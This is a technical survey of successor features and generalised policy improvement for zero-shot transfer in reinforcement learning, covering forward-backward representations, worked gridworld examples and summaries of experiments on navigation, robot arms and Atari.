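Any method that learns values can learn $\psi$ by treating each feature as a reward. If $\phi$ has one entry for every possible transition, successor features become a version of Dayan's successor representation that counts transitions.

The linear assumption is restrictive only when one fixed list of features has to cover many tasks, because for a single task the reward itself can serve as the only feature.

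### Finding the reward weights

If nobody tells the agent the weights, it can estimate them from rewarded transitions by choosing the $w$ that minimises the average squared error

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(r(s, a, s') - \phi(s, a, s')^\top w\right)^2\right]$$

Estimating $w$ from observed rewards is ordinary linear regression. In Task B, one step onto red and one step onto blue determine $a$ and $b$ exactly if the rewards are noiseless. Steps onto plain cells have $\phi = (0, 0)$ and give no information about $w$, however many the agent records. In general, determining $w$ requires as many linearly independent feature vectors as there are weights.

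A new task thus becomes a small supervised problem, and $\psi$ does not change. But $\psi^{\pi}$ describes only one policy. Multiplying it by a new $w$ gives that policy's value on the new task, which may be low, and offers little guidance on finding a better policy.

### Choosing among stored policies

The second idea in the same paper, generalised policy improvement (GPI), puts a library of old policies to use. The agent stores the successor features of policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$. Given new weights, it scores every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest score:

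$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i\; \psi^{\pi_i}(s, a)^\top w$$

It repeats this in each state, so it may follow one stored policy for a few steps and then switch to another.

The GPI theorem states that the resulting policy is at least as good as every policy in the library, from every state. If each stored value is off by at most $\epsilon$, then

$$Q^{\pi}(s, a) \;\geq\; \max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s, a) - \frac{2\epsilon}{1 - \gamma}$$

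To see why it holds, suppose the values are exact and the agent picks one action by GPI, then follows whichever stored policy gave that action its score. It does at least as well as any stored policy would from the same state, because it chose the action with the highest score. If it also picks the next action by GPI, its return stays the same or rises for the same reason. This is true of every later step, so an agent that uses GPI throughout also does at least as well as any stored policy.

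If each estimated value is off by up to $\epsilon$, the agent can choose an action whose true score is up to $2\epsilon$ below the best. It can make this mistake at every step, and the total discounted loss is at most $2\epsilon/(1 - \gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.95$ this bound is $40\epsilon$, so the guarantee is weak unless the estimates are accurate.

This example uses one state with two actions and two kinds of item. The entries below are $\psi$, the discounted number of items of each kind that a policy will collect.

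| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | (8, 1) | (3, 2) |
| Policy 2 | (1, 4) | (2, 9) |

Three different tasks then give these scores.

| Reward weights | Best score for left | Best score for right | GPI goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 9, from policy 1 | 11, from policy 2 | right |
| (1, −1) | 7, from policy 1 | 1, from policy 1 | left |
| (−1, −1) | −5, from policy 2 | −5, from policy 1 | either way |

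In the last task both items are harmful, and standing still would earn 0. Both actions score −5 because neither stored policy avoids both items. The theorem still holds, since −5 is no worse than what the stored policies earn, but both policies do badly here. A third policy that kept away from all items would have $\psi = (0, 0)$ and score 0, so the agent would follow it.

*Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the rule, scoring every stored policy on a new task and acting on the highest score.

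### Navigation: 250 tasks in a row

Task B simplifies the first experiment in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*. That experiment used a continuous version of the four rooms, with twelve objects of three classes and a goal region in the farthest room. For each task, the researchers drew a reward for each class at random between −1 and 1. The agent went through 250 tasks, with 20,000 steps on each.

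The agent, SFQL, learned successor features with an algorithm like Q-learning. Whenever the task changed, it stored its current $\psi$, began a new one and used GPI over all of them. One version received four exact features, one for each class and one for the goal. Other versions learned their features from the rewards of the first 20 tasks. The baselines were plain Q-learning, which started afresh on each task, and probabilistic policy reuse, which sometimes follows an old policy while it learns a new one.

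Policy reuse earned about twice the average return of Q-learning, and every version of SFQL earned more than twice the return of policy reuse. The versions with learned features reached good performance sooner than the one with exact features. The researchers suggest this is because learned features are active almost everywhere, which gives the agent a signal on most steps, whereas exact features are zero until the agent touches an object.

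*Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* tests SFQL without generalised policy improvement (GPI) to find the source of its gain. Without GPI, SFQL beat policy reuse early on because it carried its last $\psi$ over to the next task, but the two soon improved at the same rate. Only the version with GPI kept its lead. In another test, adding useless objects and random noise to the features lowered returns gradually, and the two effects were roughly additive.

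These returns reflect what the agent learned during each task's 20,000 steps, so they measure faster learning more than zero-shot behaviour. The closest result to zero-shot is a snapshot taken 200 steps into new tasks. By then the agent had a good estimate of the reward, and its stored successor features already gave it informative values.

### The arm: eight targets without training

The second experiment separated training tasks from held-out ones. A simulated arm with two joints had to move its tip to a target and hold it there, and the reward at each step was higher the closer the tip was. The agents trained on four of the 12 targets, for 200,000 steps each, and the other eight were used only for testing. The successor-feature agent used a separate neural network for each training target. The baseline was DQN, a deep version of Q-learning, made goal-conditioned by adding the target's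 coordinates to its input.

On each training target, the successor-feature agent soon performed nearly as well as a DQN trained on that target alone. Its returns on all the other targets, including the eight without policies of their own, rose at the same time, and it outperformed the DQN baseline.

The held-out targets were not entirely new to the agent, however, because the 12 basic features were the distances to all 12 targets, including the test targets. The agent therefore learned during training how close each stored policy would bring the arm to every test target. At test time it received a weight vector with a single 1, which selected the distance to the current target. The experiment is good evidence that GPI can build a policy for a target that has no stored policy. But a thirteenth target would have had no feature, and the agent could only have approximated its reward from the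 12 existing features.

### Training rewards as features

Successor features still require a set of basic features, and learning these alongside $\psi$ is difficult. $\psi$ depends on the basic features, which are still changing, while the data for learning the basic features depend on the policies that $\psi$ produces. In *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018) found that this circular dependence made learning unstable in practice, so they used the rewards of the training tasks as the features.

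The rewards of $d$ training tasks with linearly independent weights, used as features, can express every task that the $d$ original features can. Suppose one training task gives a reward of 1 for each colour, $w_1 = (1, 1)$, and another gives 1 for red and −1 for blue, $w_2 = (1, -1)$. A new task with $w = (3, 1)$ has exactly the reward $2r_1 + r_2$, so the agent can describe it without any notion of red or blue. Each entry of $\psi$ is then the ordinary action value of one stored policy under one training task's reward, and the agent can learn it from real rewards instead of estimated features.

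Barreto and colleagues also proved a guarantee for rewards that no weighted sum of the features matches exactly. The possible loss grows in proportion to the largest gap, on any step, between the true reward and the nearest reward the features can express.

The experiment used a 3D room that the agent saw only through first-person images. The room held five each of televisions, balls, hats and balloons, and a new object appeared whenever the agent picked one up. Each task assigned a reward to each of the four object types. The agent trained on tasks that each rewarded one type, then faced nine test tasks with positive, negative or mixed rewards. One version of the agent only fitted $w$ to the test task and relied on GPI. A second version also learned a new policy for the test task and added it to the library. Three baselines shared the architecture but learned each test task by ordinary reinforcement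 learning, two of them starting from networks already trained on the training tasks.

The version that only fitted $w$ performed well almost immediately, whereas the baselines needed many millions of steps. It even handled negative rewards, which it had not met in training. On some tasks the baselines eventually matched or overtook it. The version that also learned a new policy beat the other methods on almost every task. Where all rewards were positive, the new policy added almost nothing, and GPI kept alternating between the old ones. On tasks with negative rewards, GPI eventually selected the new policy over the old ones, which suggests the library lacked something those tasks needed.

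The researchers also tried four training tasks, only three of which were independent, so no weighting could give hats and balloons different rewards. Transfer was worse on some tasks, but the overall effect was small.

### Which policies to store

Features that can express every reward do not guarantee a useful library. Barreto and colleagues illustrate this by reversing the sign of all the training rewards. The reversed rewards can express the same tasks as the originals, but the best policy for each one is to stand still, and a library of such policies is useless when a new task rewards picking things up. The (−1, −1) example has the opposite problem, because its library holds only policies that collect. Barreto and colleagues left open the question of which policies to include.

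In *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer Using Generalized Policy Updates*, Alver and Precup (2021) show which policies to store in a restricted case. For $n$ kinds of item they store $n$ policies, each trained with a positive weight on its own kind and negative weights on all the others. Each policy then collects only its own kind, so its successor features are zero for the other kinds. They prove that GPI over these $n$ policies earns the highest possible total reward for every $w$. The proof assumes deterministic dynamics and items that the agent can collect separately. It also assumes undiscounted rewards, so a slow route is as good as a fast one.

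They tested this in a 10 × 10 grid with red and green items, on 17 tasks. The usual library, which has one policy per colour trained with zero weight on the other colour, failed when one colour was good and the other bad, because a policy that is indifferent to green items walks over them. The two policies trained with a negative weight on the other colour did well on all 17 tasks, and adding up to three more policies did not improve the results. Three other methods for building varied libraries each left gaps. The training tasks in the 3D room also put no penalty on the other types, which may be why a specialised policy won there once negative rewards appeared.

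None of the 17 tasks had two negative weights, because Alver and Precup consider such tasks uninteresting. This excludes the case where the worked example went wrong, and two policies that each collect something are unlikely to help there.

Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer*, keep the discount and allow random dynamics. They observe that weighting features is the same problem as weighting competing objectives, such as speed and energy use, which already had a theory. A convex coverage set contains a best policy for every weighting. They prove that GPI over such a set is optimal for every task whose weights are non-negative and sum to 1.

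Their algorithm builds the set one policy at a time.

1. It trains one policy for each feature alone, with a weight of 1 on that feature and 0 on the rest.
2. It finds the weightings at which the best stored policy changes. If two policies collect (8, 1) and (2, 9) from the start, they tie at weights of about (0.57, 0.43), where both earn 5.
3. It estimates how much a new policy could gain at each tie. No policy can collect more than 8 of the first item or 9 of the second, so the best conceivable return here is about 8.4, a gain of 3.4.
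4. It trains a policy for the tie with the largest possible gain, and repeats until no tie is left to check.

Checking only the ties is enough because the largest shortfall of the library always lies at one of them.

In a small treasure-hunting grid, GPI over the first three policies reproduced every policy in the full coverage set. On a simulated arm with four targets, the algorithm solved the problem after five policies, while its rivals had not caught up after fifteen. Alver and Precup's library did poorly in a four-room maze, which Alegre and colleagues attribute to the library ignoring the discount. The tasks also differed in that none had a negative weight, and Alver and Precup's policies have their advantage when items must be avoided.

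The restriction to non-negative weights matters more than Alegre and colleagues suggest. It excludes tasks with weights such as (1, −1), which no positive scaling can make non-negative. They call the restriction harmless because the scale of rewards does not affect the best policy, but that argument does not cover these tasks. Repeating each feature with its sign reversed would include them, but it would double the number of features and probably enlarge the library.

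In *Successor Feature Sets*, Brantley, Mehri and Gordon (2021) replace the stored list of policies with a single representation of the successor features of all possible policies. An agent can use it to find the best policy for any reward weights. Their exact method works only in small environments with known dynamics, and they do not expect it to scale.

### When the dynamics change

Stored successor features predict where actions lead, so they become inaccurate if the dynamics change, even when the reward weights are correct. *Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) adds a second set of weights for the dynamics, assuming that the transition probabilities are also a weighted sum of known features. The test environment is a 3 × 4 grid where the agent sometimes slips sideways. The agent trained on four combinations of slip probability and step cost and was then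 tested on 620.

Given the correct weights for each combination, the agent chose the optimal action in 93.6% of states on average. A successor-feature agent with the same training but no weights for the dynamics did so in 86.7%, and its value estimates were most accurate near the average slip probability of its training set. The grid is tiny, and someone still has to supply the features for the dynamics.

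### The four example tasks as reward weights

Task B fits this form exactly, with $w = (a, b)$. In the earlier case, where blue is 3 moves away and red is 10, a policy that heads for blue and paces there has $\psi = (0, 18.05)$, and a policy that heads for red has $\psi = (12.60, 0)$. GPI compares $12.60a$ with $18.05b$, so it finds the same threshold of $a/b = 1.43$ on its own. If both rewards are negative, the library also needs a policy that avoids both colours.

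Task A needs a feature that identifies the goal cell, which the two colour features cannot do. With 104 features, one per cell, a weight vector can specify any goal, but the stored policies may not help the agent reach it. If none of them passes through the new goal, every action scores 0 until the agent happens to be next to it. Task A also ends when the agent reaches the goal, but successor features learned without that ending also count later visits.

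The same 104 features can express Task C, but each stored policy then takes 43,264 numbers, and the agent must see a reward from every cell to find $w$. With fewer features, the agent can only approximate the task, and the possible loss depends on how far the true reward is from the closest one those features can express.

Task D still needs the extra state entry that records a visit to $x$, because a feature describes only a single step. Alver and Precup tried a similar task, in which the agent had to collect all items of one kind before the other. They trained a second policy to choose new reward weights in each state, and GPI used those weights to select actions. The agent learned faster with their library than with the usual one and eventually matched a DQN trained for the task, but it needed training on the new task to do so.

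## Universal successor features and reward weights outside the training set

A library of successor features needs a separate set for every policy and has no predictions for policies it does not hold. *Universal Successor Features Approximators* (Borsa, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) replaces the library with a single network that takes a description of the policy as an extra input.

### One network for many policies

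The description is a vector of reward weights. Every weight vector $z$ defines a task, and every task has an optimal policy, so $z$ can serve as the name of that policy, $\pi_z$. The network $\psi(s, a, z)$ predicts the successor features of $\pi_z$, and the value of that policy on a task with reward weights $w$ is

$$Q(s, a, w, z) = \psi(s, a, z)^\top w$$

The network predicts the features that the policy selected by the vector $z$ will encounter, and the reward weights $w$ convert that prediction into a value. A universal value function, the goal-conditioned network of Schaul and colleagues, uses one input to specify both the policy and the task, so it can only give the value of the best policy for $w$ on task $w$ itself. With two vectors, an agent can also estimate how much reward a policy trained for red cells would collect if only blue cells gave reward.

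Borsa and colleagues train the network on the successor-feature version of the Bellman equation:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\left\| \phi(s, a, s') + \gamma\, \bar\psi(s', a', z) - \psi(s, a, z) \right\|^2\right], \qquad a' = \arg\max_b \psi(s', b, z)^\top z$$

Here $\bar\psi$ is a copy of the network used to compute the target. The weights $w$ do not appear in the loss, but they affect which data the agent collects. The agent acts on a training task $w$, then updates the network for several policy vectors drawn at random, often from a Gaussian centred on $w$.

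The agent can therefore train many policies on one transition. Suppose it steps onto a red cell, so $\phi = (1, 0)$. In the next state, the best action for the red-seeking policy, $z = (1, 0)$, has successor features $(12, 1)$, and the best action for the blue-seeking policy, $z = (0, 1)$, has $(2, 14)$. With a discount of 0.95, the targets are $(12.4, 0.95)$ for the red-seeking policy and $(2.9, 13.3)$ for the blue-seeking one.

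Some later versions use a weaker loss. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* (2023) multiplies the error by $z$ before squaring it, so only the total value on the policy's own task has to be right. For $z = (1, 0)$, this loss doesn't constrain the second entry of $\psi$. That does no harm if the agent scores $\pi_z$ only on task $z$, but scoring $\pi_z$ on $w = (1, -1)$ requires the second entry to be right too.

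### Choosing which policies to compare

Given a new task $w'$, the agent applies GPI over a set $C$ of policy vectors, which it can choose freely:

$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_{z \in C} \psi(s, a, z)^\top w'$$

If $C$ holds only the training weights, the method is the same as the earlier one of stored policies. If $C$ holds only $w'$, the agent relies on the network's prediction for a policy it may never have trained, as a universal value function does. $C$ can also combine the training weights with $w'$ or include random samples.

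A bound on the loss relative to the optimal policy shows the trade-off:

$$\|Q^*_{w'} - Q^{\pi}_{w'}\|_\infty \leq \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left[\|\phi\|_\infty \min_{z \in C}\|w' - z\| + \|w'\| \max_{z \in C}\|\psi^{\pi_z} - \tilde\psi(\cdot,\cdot,z)\|_\infty\right]$$

The first term is the distance from the new task to the nearest policy vector in $C$. The second is the largest error the learned network $\tilde\psi$ makes on any policy in $C$. Adding $w'$ to $C$ reduces the distance to zero but can raise the error if the network predicts that policy badly.

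The bound is too loose to predict how well an agent will do. In Task B with $w' = (1, -1)$ and a stored policy for $(1, 0)$, the distance between the weight vectors is 1, and the first term alone allows a loss of 40. Rewards in that task lie between −1 and 1, so no two policies can differ in value by more than 40.

### Smoothness and re-evaluation

Borsa and colleagues use a one-state example to show why the two extremes generalise differently. One action gives a reward of 0 and leaves the agent where it is, and the other gives a reward of $w$ and ends the episode. The optimal value is 0 when $w$ is negative and $w$ when it is positive, so its graph against $w$ has a kink at zero.

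A universal value function interpolates the values between its training tasks. If the training weights are −1, 1 and 2, the correct values are 0, 1 and 2. A quadratic through those points gives 0.125 at $w = -0.5$, where the correct value is 0. GPI instead compares the values of the learned policies at the new weight. Staying earns 0 and leaving earns −0.5, so it chooses to stay. With one positive and one negative training weight, GPI is correct for every $w$.

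Relying on smoothness works better when the best behaviour changes gradually with the weights and there are many policies to learn. Generalised policy improvement (GPI) works better when a few policies cover most tasks, and it can use them even where the value changes abruptly.

Universal value functions and universal successor features both need experience in the relevant part of the environment. In *Preemptive Solving of Future Problems*, Carvalho, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2025) tested agents on new goals off the paths they had taken in training. Agents using universal value functions reached the goals in 0% of attempts, and those using a landmark-based form of universal successor features reached them in 7.65%. An agent that also simulated trips to nearby goals it was not pursuing succeeded in 97.74% of attempts.

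### Coffee, food and places that serve both

In the diagnostic problem in Borsa and colleagues' paper, a traveller visits a new city. The two features are the quality of the coffee and the quality of the food. The traveller can go straight to the best café, $(1, 0)$, go straight to the best restaurant, $(0, 1)$, or explore first. Exploring subtracts 0.05 from each feature but gives access to five more places with different mixtures of the two.

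Training used two tasks, coffee only and food only, and testing used about 50 blends of the two. When coffee and food each have a weight of 0.71, going straight to the café or the restaurant is worth 0.71. Exploring first carries a penalty of 0.07 but leads to a place worth 1, for a total of 0.93. GPI over the exact successor features of the two training policies does not choose to explore, because the coffee policy goes to the café even after exploring, so exploring appears to be worth only 0.64.

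A universal value function did slightly better because its network interpolated between the two training tasks. Universal successor features clearly beat both methods and soon came close to the optimum. Only the coffee and food tasks generated behaviour during training, but the features were trained on policy vectors drawn uniformly from all blends, including the one for a traveller who likes both. The test tasks were therefore new, but their weights lay within the range of the sampled policy vectors.

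Comparing five random policy vectors sometimes worked better than using the test weights alone. The comparison let the agent find a good policy in parts of the weight space where the network's prediction for the exact task was still poor.

### Four kinds of object, some of them harmful

The larger experiment used the same kind of 3D room as Barreto and colleagues' test of stored policies, with the same four object types and the same training tasks, each involving one type. The four features recorded which type the agent picked up. For every update, the agent drew 30 policy vectors from a Gaussian with variance 0.1, centred on the current task's reward weights.

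Every 20 million frames, the researchers froze the agent and tested it for 20 one-minute episodes per task. Some held-out tasks were close to the training tasks, such as the one with weights $(0, 0.9, 0, 0.1)$. Others had only positive, only negative or mixed rewards. The researchers' comparison included universal successor features with three different candidate sets and two ordinary universal value functions, one of which learned only from its own behaviour on each task.

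All the agents did fairly well on the held-out tasks, even those with negative rewards, which none had received in training. Universal successor features did considerably better than ordinary universal value functions, even when the candidate set held only the test weights. Adding the training policies to the set clearly improved the results further. But on tasks with negative rewards, the training policies alone sometimes did better than the two combined. The likely reason is the error term in the bound, since a badly predicted policy can have the highest score and lead GPI to choose a worse action.

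The agents still had some practice with negative weights. In the policy vectors sampled around the training task $(1, 0, 0, 0)$, each of the three zero entries becomes negative half the time, so seven in eight vectors have at least one negative weight. Most of these weights are small. The agent learns from them to step around a ball when the detour is short, but a task like $(1, -1, 0, 0)$ is still far from most of the sampled vectors.

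Increasing the sampling variance to 0.5 brought such tasks closer to the sampled weights. The version that used only the test weights improved considerably and almost matched GPI over the training policies. It did so with the same training tasks and rewards as before, whereas an ordinary universal value function could not improve in this way because it can only learn about the tasks it is given. In this experiment, GPI over the training policies was therefore clearly safer only when the sampling was narrow.

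### Learned features and every combination of signs

Borsa and colleagues gave their agent the features. In *Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features*, Hansen, Dabney and colleagues (2019) kept the network but had the agent learn the features without any rewards. Their method, VISR, repeats four steps.

1. It draws a weight vector $w$ at random from the unit sphere in five dimensions.
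2. The agent acts for 40 steps with $w$ as its policy vector.
3. A second network, $\phi(s)$, learns to point in the direction of $w$ in the states the agent visited, which amounts to guessing $w$ from the behaviour.
4. The agent receives $\phi(s)^\top w$ as its reward and updates $\psi$, so it learns to visit states that give away which $w$ it is following.

The agent thus learns visibly different behaviour for different weight vectors, and its training reward is defined as a weighted sum of the features. The vectors cover the whole sphere, so training includes all 32 combinations of positive and negative weights. Generalisation can still fail because a real task's reward may not be a weighted sum of the five features the agent learned.

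Hansen and colleagues tested this on 57 Atari games. The agent played each game for 250 million steps without rewards, then for 100,000 steps with them. It used the rewarded steps only to find $w$ by linear regression, without training its networks further. In the scores below, random play is 0 and human performance is 100.

| Agent | Median score | Mean score | Games at human level |
|---|---|---|---|
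| Learned features, with GPI | 8.99 | 109.16 | 12 |
| Learned features, without GPI | 6.81 | 102.31 | 11 |
| Random features, with GPI | 3.60 | 40.01 | 10 |
| Random features, without GPI | 2.16 | 35.29 | 9 |

The mean is high because a few games have very large scores. The agent's median score was about 9% of human performance, close to the 8.61% DQN reached after 10 million steps with rewards. When the regression was replaced by trying random weight vectors on the same data and keeping the one with the best return, the median fell to 3.45%.

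VISR is weak at exploration, and *APS* (2021) tries to fix this while keeping the same link between policy vectors and reward weights. Other methods learn the features in a separate stage, before the successor features. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier compare these methods systematically in *Does Zero shot Reinforcement Learning Exist*. Di Ventura and colleagues point out that nothing in the first stage makes the features suitable for predicting successor features in the second, so errors can compound.

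Camera images make the second stage harder. In *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one such method on a simulated walker that had to stand. With images as input, its reward estimates still rose with the true returns, but its value estimates followed them only weakly, so the agent could recognise the task and still misjudge what its policies would achieve. Training the image encoder separately, to predict the dynamics, largely restored the link between value estimates and returns.

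### What Robust Successor Features establishes

Robust Successor Features, which adds weights for the dynamics, did better than universal successor features in its grid tests, but those tests did not include reward signs unseen in training. The only reward that varied was the penalty for each step, from −0.01 to −0.20, and training included −0.02 and −0.20. The slip probabilities stayed within the training range, and four of the 620 test settings were also used in training.

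The other comparisons suggest that the gain comes mostly from varying the dynamics during training. A version trained with one step cost and two slip probabilities chose the optimal action in 91.3% of states, close to the full method's 93.6%, although its value estimates were the worst of all. A version trained with two step costs and one slip probability chose the optimal action in 86.8% of states, almost the same as universal successor features.

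Nikulski and colleagues also prove a bound on GPI when the dynamics change. Their predictions follow the new dynamics for only one step and then revert to those of the stored task. The resulting error term grows with the cube of $1/(1 - \gamma)$. At a discount of 0.95, the bound is informative only if the transition probabilities differ by less than about 0.003 in total for each action. Every stored task must also be that close to the new one, because any of them can have the highest score. When the dynamics differ noticeably, the only evidence is the grid experiment.

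### Task B with unfamiliar signs

Suppose an agent trains on Task B with weights of $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, so neither colour ever gives a negative reward. At test time, blue is 3 moves away and red is 10, as before.

If the reward is now 1 for red and −1 for blue, the red-seeking policy scores 12.60 and the blue-seeking one −18.05, so the GPI agent heads for red. This works as long as its route avoids blue. Nothing in training rewarded the red-seeking policy for avoiding blue, and GPI finds a detour only if a stored policy happens to take a blue-free route from some neighbouring cell.

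With $(1, -1)$ as the policy vector, the network is meant to directly represent a policy that goes round the blue cells. Kim, Park and Kim warn in *Constrained GPI for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* that the network's errors can be large when the new weights have the opposite signs from the training weights, and that GPI with the new policy included may then do worse than GPI with the training policies alone. They compute lower and upper limits for the best possible value and keep the network's estimate between them.

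The lower limit is the best score of any training policy on the new task, here 12.60 if its route avoids blue. For the upper limit, Kim and colleagues write the new task as a combination of training tasks, $(1, -1) = 1 \times (1, 0) - 1 \times (0, 1)$. No policy can collect more than 12.60 from red, and the best it can do on blue is avoid it, so the upper limit is also 12.60. If the network predicted a value of 30, the method would cut it to 12.60. *Policy Caches with Successor Features* had earlier given such limits only for positive combinations of training tasks, which excludes this one. Kim and colleagues report large improvements over ordinary GPI in three environments, including a 3D room seen through images.

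If both colours give a reward of −1, the limits are −12.60 and 0, which are much less useful. Standing still would earn 0, but neither stored policy stands still. With GPI, however, the agent can avoid the colours by delaying its arrival at them. Under the red-seeking policy, a step towards red scores −12.60, a bump into a wall −11.97 and a step away from red −11.38. The agent therefore steps away, repeats the comparison in the next cell and never reaches red, provided it doesn't cross blue as it retreats. The GPI theorem guarantees only −12.60. The best and second-best scores differ by about 5%, so a network error of that size could make the agent stop avoiding the colours.

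The agent can also prepare for these signs in advance, because the loss does not contain $w$. It can train the policy for $z = (-1, -1)$ on steps it recorded while collecting red and blue, without ever receiving a negative reward. Borsa and colleagues went further in one experiment and added four tasks with a negative weight to the training set. Two colours have only four combinations of signs, but 50 features would have about $10^{15}$.

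## Forward-backward representations, which learn the reward features from data

Before an agent can use successor features, a person or a separate training criterion must choose the basic features. These features limit which tasks the agent can represent. With only one feature for red cells and one for blue, an agent in the four-room maze cannot represent a reward on a plain cell, and the regression that finds the reward weights leaves out that part of the task.

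Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, learn the basic features and the successor features together from transitions without rewards. Their forward-backward (FB) representation has two networks. The forward network describes where each policy goes from a given state and action. The backward network describes what leads to each state, and its outputs are the basic features.

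### The successor measure and its two factors

Dayan's successor representation counts discounted visits to each state. In a continuous space, the chance of landing on any exact state is usually zero, so the successor measure counts visits to a region $X$ instead:

$$M^{\pi}(s, a, X) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_{t+1} \in X \mid s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a,\ \pi)$$

In the maze, $X$ can be a single cell, so the successor measure of one policy is a table with 416 rows, one per state-action pair, and 104 columns, one per cell.

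FB approximates these tables for a whole family of policies $\pi_z$, where the task vector $z$ is a list of $d$ numbers:

$$M^{\pi_z}(s, a, s') \approx F(s, a, z)^\top B(s')\, \rho(s'), \qquad \pi_z(s) = \arg\max_a F(s, a, z)^\top z$$

Here $\rho(s')$ is the share of the dataset made up of $s'$. The agent that steps back and forth between two red cells makes an expected 10.26 discounted visits to the nearer one. If that cell is 2% of the data, $F^\top B$ should equal $10.26 / 0.02 = 513$. The contrastive critic for goals estimates the logarithm of the same kind of ratio, but only for the mixture of policies that collected the data, whereas FB has a separate estimate for each $z$.

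### Training without rewards

The successor measure obeys the same recursion as Dayan's representation, and training uses it by repeating these steps.

1. The algorithm draws a recorded transition $(s, a, s_+)$, an unrelated state $s'$ from the same data and a random task vector $z$.
2. It finds the next action $a_+$ that $\pi_z$ would take in $s_+$, the one with the highest $F(s_+, a_+, z)^\top z$. With continuous actions, a separate policy network learns to make this choice.
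3. It updates $F$ and $B$ to reduce the temporal-difference loss below, in which $\bar F$ and $\bar B$ are slowly updated copies of the two networks.
4. It also reduces an orthonormality loss on $B$.

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(F(s, a, z)^\top B(s') - \gamma \bar F(s_+, a_+, z)^\top \bar B(s')\right)^2\right] - 2\, \mathbb{E}\left[F(s, a, z)^\top B(s_+)\right]$$

The first term pulls the estimate for a random state $s'$ towards $\gamma$ times the estimate one step later. The second raises the estimate for $s_+$, the state the agent reached. If $s_+$ makes up 2% of the data, the loss is lowest when the estimate for $s_+$ equals $\gamma$ times the estimate one step later, plus $1/0.02 = 50$. Multiplying 50 by $\rho = 0.02$ gives one visit.

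Expanding the squared error of the recursion produces this form, which avoids relying on a reward for landing exactly on $s'$ that would almost always be zero. Every transition lands somewhere, so the second term gets a signal from all of them.

The orthonormality loss is needed because only the product $F^\top B$ matters in the factorisation, so doubling $B$ and halving $F$ would change nothing. The extra loss fixes the scale by pushing the average of $B(s)B(s)^\top$ over the data towards the identity matrix:

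$$L_{\text{ortho}} = \mathbb{E}_{s, s' \sim \rho}\left[(B(s)^\top B(s'))^2\right] - 2\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho}\left[\|B(s)\|^2\right]$$

As with universal successor features, one transition can train any number of policies.

### From a reward to a policy

When a reward function arrives, the value of $\pi_z$ is the sum of visits times rewards. Substituting the factorisation gives

$$Q^{\pi_z}_r(s, a) = \sum_{s'} F(s, a, z)^\top B(s')\, \rho(s')\, r(s') = F(s, a, z)^\top z_r, \qquad z_r = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho}[B(s)\, r(s)]$$

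At test time, the agent therefore computes $z_r$ by taking states from the data, multiplying $B(s)$ by the reward in each and averaging the results. It then follows $\pi_{z_r}$ without any gradient steps or planning. The states must come from the same distribution as in training, or the average must include a correction for the difference.

For Task A, a goal cell $g$, the task vector is $B(g)$, since the scale of a reward does not affect the best policy. For Task B it is $a z_{\text{red}} + b z_{\text{blue}}$, where $z_{\text{red}}$ is the vector for a reward of 1 on red cells and 0 elsewhere. Task C has a different reward in every cell, and its vector is the same average taken over all 104 rewards. To reach $g$ while avoiding forbidden states, the agent can subtract a multiple of those states' $B$ vectors from $B(g)$.

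Touati and Ollivier prove that if the factorisation is exact for every $z$, then $\pi_{z_r}$ is optimal for every bounded reward $r$. By definition, $\pi_{z_r}$ takes the action with the highest $F(s, a, z_r)^\top z_r$, which, by the equation above, is the policy's own action value. Because the policy takes the action it values most in every state, its action values satisfy the recursion for $Q^*$, so no policy does better.

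The guarantee weakens gradually as the factorisation becomes less accurate. If, for every state and action, the average error of $F^\top B$ over the data is at most $\epsilon$, then the policy loses at most $3\epsilon \max|r| / (1 - \gamma)$. This bound is loose. With a discount of 0.95, the discounted visits add up to 20, so a 1% error in that total gives $\epsilon = 0.2$. For rewards between 0 and 1, the bound then allows a loss of 12, when no return can exceed 20.

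In the 2021 experiments, FB matched goal-conditioned Q-learning in two mazes, on a simulated robot arm and in the video game Ms. Pac-Man, once $d$ was large enough. In Ms. Pac-Man, with 148 positions as goals, the goal-conditioned baseline failed entirely without hindsight relabelling, and FB learned faster even when the baseline used it. However, the backward network in Ms. Pac-Man received only the player's coordinates. This built in the knowledge that rewards depend on position, so the features did not come entirely from data.

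FB could also do tasks that could not be given to the trained goal-conditioned policies, such as going to the nearer of two goals or avoiding forbidden places. The evidence for these tasks is a set of successful example trajectories, with no success rates.

### Which rewards a short task vector loses

A vector of $d$ numbers cannot describe every reward in a large environment. Touati and Ollivier's example of a ring-shaped corridor shows what is lost. Suppose the corridor has 12 cells arranged like a clock face, and the agent can step clockwise, step anticlockwise or stay. Let $B(s)$ be the two coordinates of cell $s$ on the circle, and let $F(s, a, z)$ be the coordinates of the cell that action $a$ leads to.

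Suppose the agent is at 12 o'clock and the goal is at 3 o'clock. The score $F^\top z$ is the cosine of the angle between the next cell and the goal, so stepping clockwise scores 0.5, staying scores 0 and stepping anticlockwise scores −0.5. The agent therefore steps clockwise, which is the right direction. A task vector of only two numbers is enough for it to choose correctly for any other start and goal too.

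The agent does badly on other rewards. If the cells at 3 and 9 o'clock are equally rewarding, their vectors cancel, so $z_r$ is zero and every action has the same value. If the rewards are at 3 and 5 o'clock, the sum points to 4 o'clock, so the agent walks there, stops and earns nothing. Two numbers can represent only a smooth wave of reward with a single peak. A real FB representation has many more dimensions, but it blurs rewards in the same way. With $d = 25$ in the discrete four-room maze, Touati and Ollivier's agent often stopped right next to its goal. The blurring was much weaker with $d = 75$. They expect a small $d$ to preserve long-range structure first and lose local detail.

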